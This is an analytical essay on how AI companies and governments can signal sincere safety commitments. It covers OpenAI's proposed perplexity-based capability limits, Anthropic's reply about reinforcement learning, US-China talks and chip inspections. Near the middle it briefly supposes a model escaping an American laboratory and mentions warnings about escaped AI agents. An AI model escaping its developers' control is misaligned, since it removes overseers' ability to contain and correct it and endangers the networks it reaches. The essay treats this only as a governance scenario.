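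Anthropic's refusal gives foreigners limited reassurance. Amodei objects to the mass surveillance of Americans but supports lawful foreign intelligence work, and the company offered to help the Pentagon make autonomous weapons more reliable. Someone in Delhi or Shanghai can reasonably conclude that Anthropic will defy its government over some dangers, and still not expect it to do so for them.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

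On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes their two principles, which are that the limits should be "evolving" and that a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Saying so commits them to nothing, since nobody can yet force OpenAI to make that choice.

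The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose between 10 equally likely next words. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss:

loss = ln(10) ≈ 2.30

If a company agreed to stop at a perplexity of 8, it could not train a model to a loss below about 2.08 until it had shown that it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

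Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but warned that loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stop at a loss of 2.08 and go on making its model more dangerous in this second stage. Kaplan argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

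Both companies gave up some advantage by publishing their curves, because laboratories rarely share such data and competitors can learn from it. But the loss was similar for both and probably small, so a strategic company could have done the same to look responsible.

A limit that actually stopped a company would be a much better signal. The limits depend on how AI compares with people rather than with rival models, so the leader would reach each one first and have to wait while others caught up. That would be a serious loss to a company or government that wanted the lead for its own sake. But as long as every limit lies beyond current models, no company has to stop. Downes, a Canadian education researcher, thinks the proposal amounts to a "fancy" way of saying there are no limits. His complaint will be fair if companies raise each limit as they approach it.

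OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also says that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems, and that AI strengthens American national security. An outsider might therefore doubt that OpenAI would be allowed to stop if a Chinese company were close behind. The proposal would be more convincing if the companies set the first few limits now and let someone else decide when the safeguards were good enough. Foreigners would learn most from the first limit that delays an American model while a Chinese competitor is catching up.

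### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held what China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called their first AI dialogue during Xi Jinping's US visit in late September 2026. They also agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, as *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports. Xie said a second round in November would deal with misuse.

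Talks alone reveal little about a government's motives, because one using safety as a cover for dominance would also attend, partly to look reasonable and partly to learn what the other side knows. The incident channel is useful anyway, because a warning about escaped AI agents helps the country that receives it, whatever the sender's motives. CSET points to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up after the Cuban missile crisis even though they didn't trust each other.

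A government could make its safety concerns more credible by using the channel to report its own failures. Suppose a model escapes from an American laboratory and officials tell Beijing within hours, before the press finds out. Doing so exposes a weakness and invites criticism, which a government interested only in its lead would try to avoid. One worried about accidents would accept the embarrassment to give Chinese networks time to prepare. Silence would be harder to interpret, since outsiders can't easily tell whether officials hid an incident or had none to report.

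### What China could offer in return

Xie argued in the same interview that openness doesn't create insecurity, citing a Chinese open model that had helped stop the July attack on Hugging Face. One success shows that open models can help defenders, but attackers can download them too. China also gives up little by praising openness, since free models win it users worldwide.

Beijing would send a stronger signal by stopping a Chinese company from publishing a powerful model's weights because independent tests showed that the model could help make a biological weapon. China would lose foreign users and prestige to prevent a danger aimed mostly at other countries. Beijing would also have to restrict the model at home. Otherwise it might only be keeping a valuable technology to itself, as its October draft on export controls already suggests.

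China could also require its laboratories to publish their safety tests. By Anthropic's count, most of the leading ones had not done so. Such a rule would take little effort, so it would prove little about motives, but it would still be useful because anyone can check the results on models whose weights are public.

China could address Washington's main worry by letting inspectors see where its imported chips end up. It would lose some privacy if the chips were running online shops and hospitals, but a government that meant to divert them to military laboratories would be much less likely to agree, because it would lose either the secret or the chips. Chinese officials might fear that American inspectors would spy, as Soviet officials feared in 1946, but inspectors from Brazil or Singapore could carry out most of the inspections.

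Chinese leaders may find it harder than American ones to commit themselves credibly, because they face no competitive elections and no court that could hold them to a promise. They would have to rely more on measures that require a material sacrifice, such as inspections or a deposit. China could also offer poorer members binding votes in the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed, including votes on Chinese export licences. This would be more convincing than Beijing's repeated statements that AI should not belong to the major powers.

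Neither government will want to go first, and the Baruch Plan's order of steps raised the same problem. They could start with an exchange small enough that either side could bear the loss if the other cheated. The United States might license 10,000 chips for one civilian data centre in China, and China might admit inspectors there before the chips arrived. If the inspections went well for a year, both sides could add a second site. People value an offer less when it comes from a rival, so it would probably help if a third country drafted the terms.
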